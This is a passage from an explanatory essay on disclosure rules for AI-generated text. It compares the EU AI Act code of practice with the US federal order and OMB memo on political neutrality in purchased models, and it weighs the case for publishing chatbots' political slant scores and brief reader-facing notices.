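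The code is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Signatories agree to use an icon with the letters "AI" or an equivalent label. The code encourages but does not require them to say whether AI generated the text or only modified it, and what it changed. These details would address the mistake that Altay and Gilardi identified.

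European law comes closest to requiring disclosure of a machine's aims in its treatment of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating. The guidelines require these agents to disclose whom they are acting for. Somebody who learns that a message comes from a tram builder's agent can guess its purpose, even without seeing the agent's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest going further by borrowing from a separate EU law on political advertising, which doesn't cover chatbots but requires advertisements to name their sponsors and explain how they target people.

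### What the American government asks of its suppliers

The United States has a federal policy that deals directly with political lean in language models, but it applies only to models that federal agencies buy. President Trump signed the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into their answers.

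The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model could therefore argue for one party and still comply, provided it did so openly. The principle doesn't cover a lean that comes from the training data by accident.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, explains how agencies must apply the order. Russell Vought heads the White House budget office, which issued this memo on 11 December. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* describes it as directing companies to measure and disclose political bias. The text is weaker than that. Agencies must ask every supplier for four things:

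- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often includes some test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

If an agency thinks it needs more information, it may request the results of political bias tests, the model's standing instructions, and information about features that make the model cite its sources, among other things. The memo mentions that agencies may want this extra detail for models that the public will use, but it doesn't require them to pass it on to the people who read the model's answers.

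The website Lawfare objects that suppliers can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts are exempt. The second objection is a little harsh, since agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend one. The first is fair, because the memo suggests comparing answers to matched political prompts but lets the supplier choose the method. A company could pick the test on which its model does best. Grok 4, for example, scored 96% for even-handedness on matched requests in 2025, the same year that Americans rated the models of its maker, xAI, as the second most slanted after OpenAI's.

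Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and by May the Department of Energy (2026) was applying the principles in its own guidance. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The European and American rules overlap very little:

| Disclosure | EU AI Act, to users and readers | US memo, to the purchasing agency |
|---|---|---|
| That a machine wrote the text | Yes, with exceptions | No |
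| Which sources it used | No | Only if the agency asks for this feature |
| What instructions it had | No, but agents must name whom they act for | Only if the agency asks |
| How its texts usually lean | No | Only if the agency asks |

### Publishing slant scores

Neither set of rules requires a company to tell readers how its model leans, which they would need to know to correct for an unintended slant. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment suggests that readers would use this information, since warnings that ChatGPT favoured the other party reduced persuasion by up to 28%. But the warnings did not have to be accurate to have this effect, so a published score would have to be accurate to avoid misleading readers in a new way.

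The usual objection is that there is no agreed neutral point. A score of "6 points to the left" could be measured from the midpoint between parties, from equal approval or from fidelity to evidence, and each can put neutral in a different place. Toff and Simon note that journalism has no agreed definition of neutrality either. A company or government that publishes a single number has chosen one of these standards without saying so, and most readers will take the number for a measurement of the truth.

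This is a strong objection to publishing a distance from neutrality, but a weaker one to publishing comparisons. Suppose two models read the same evidence about a tram line, and one rates it at 60 out of 100 and the other at 54. Whatever the right rating is, at least one model is off by 3 or more points. A reader who knows that the models differ has a reason to consult both, even without knowing which is closer to neutral. The comparison could include familiar newspapers as well as other models. Many Americans would understand a statement such as "On taxes, this chatbot's wording is closer to the Washington Post's than to the Washington Times's", and a researcher could check it.

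Comparing models only with one another will not reveal a lean they all share, so the comparisons should include human texts. Readers also can't correct for a report's lean as precisely with a relative score as they could with a known bias.

Scores are also averages, so they can mislead a reader about a particular text. Suppose a model usually rates transport projects too high but rates one tram line correctly. A reader who corrects for the usual slant will rate the tram line too low. Separate scores for separate subjects would reduce such mistakes, especially for models like Grok, whose lean changes with the task. They would not help when a user or a campaign has told the model which side to take, because the reader then needs to see the instructions.

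Companies may also train their models to do well on whatever test becomes standard. A model might then avoid the phrases the test counts without selecting facts any more fairly. Scores would be harder to game if several groups used different methods and kept some questions secret until after the test.

The risk of government misuse is more serious, as the American order shows. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) points out that the order lists "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases it aims to keep out. Some people regard those ideas as a partisan agenda and others as ordinary fairness. A government that classes them as bias has taken a side before anyone runs a test. A later administration could keep the same procedure and list different ideas.

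Under the memo, agencies should also write the requirements into contracts so that they can cancel if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. If a government insisted that crime had doubled when the records showed a 20% fall, its officials might treat a correct answer as evidence of bias. A company with a large federal contract would then have an incentive to make its model vaguer about crime. The truth-seeking principle should protect the correct answer, but the same government would judge whether the model had followed it.

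The order covers only federal purchases, and the memo expressly leaves out rules for other uses of AI. These limits offer some protection, since a company could sell the government one version and everyone else another. But maintaining two versions costs money, and some companies might prefer to change the model for all users.

A government can accuse a company of bias without measuring anything, so keeping slant scores secret would not remove the danger. Published tests would let the company and everyone else check the accusation. The risk comes mainly from letting one official body define neutrality, measure it and punish departures from it. Independent researchers could measure slant instead and publish their prompts, the models' answers and their scoring rules, as Anthropic has partly done with its own test. Readers who disagreed with the researchers' definition of neutrality could then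 apply their own to the same answers. This seems better than having a single official score or no score at all.

### Getting it in front of the reader

A reader will not study a technical report before asking a chatbot about taxes, so the most useful information has to fit in a line or two. A chatbot could state "This answer relies mainly on one campaign's website" or "In tests on taxes, this model gave more of the left's arguments than the right's", with the details behind a link. It should show these notices only where they matter, because the Commission's guidelines warn that people stop paying attention to notices they see too often, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the effect of their card to fade with repetition.

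Researchers testing such notices need to measure more than trust or persuasion, since a notice that makes readers distrust everything will also reduce persuasion. Lin and Zhang's experiment included both true and false posts, so it could measure whether a label helped people tell them apart. Researchers could do the same with balanced and slanted articles, adding each of the four disclosures to some copies at random. A good disclosure would lower readers' trust in the slanted articles without changing their trust in the balanced ones.
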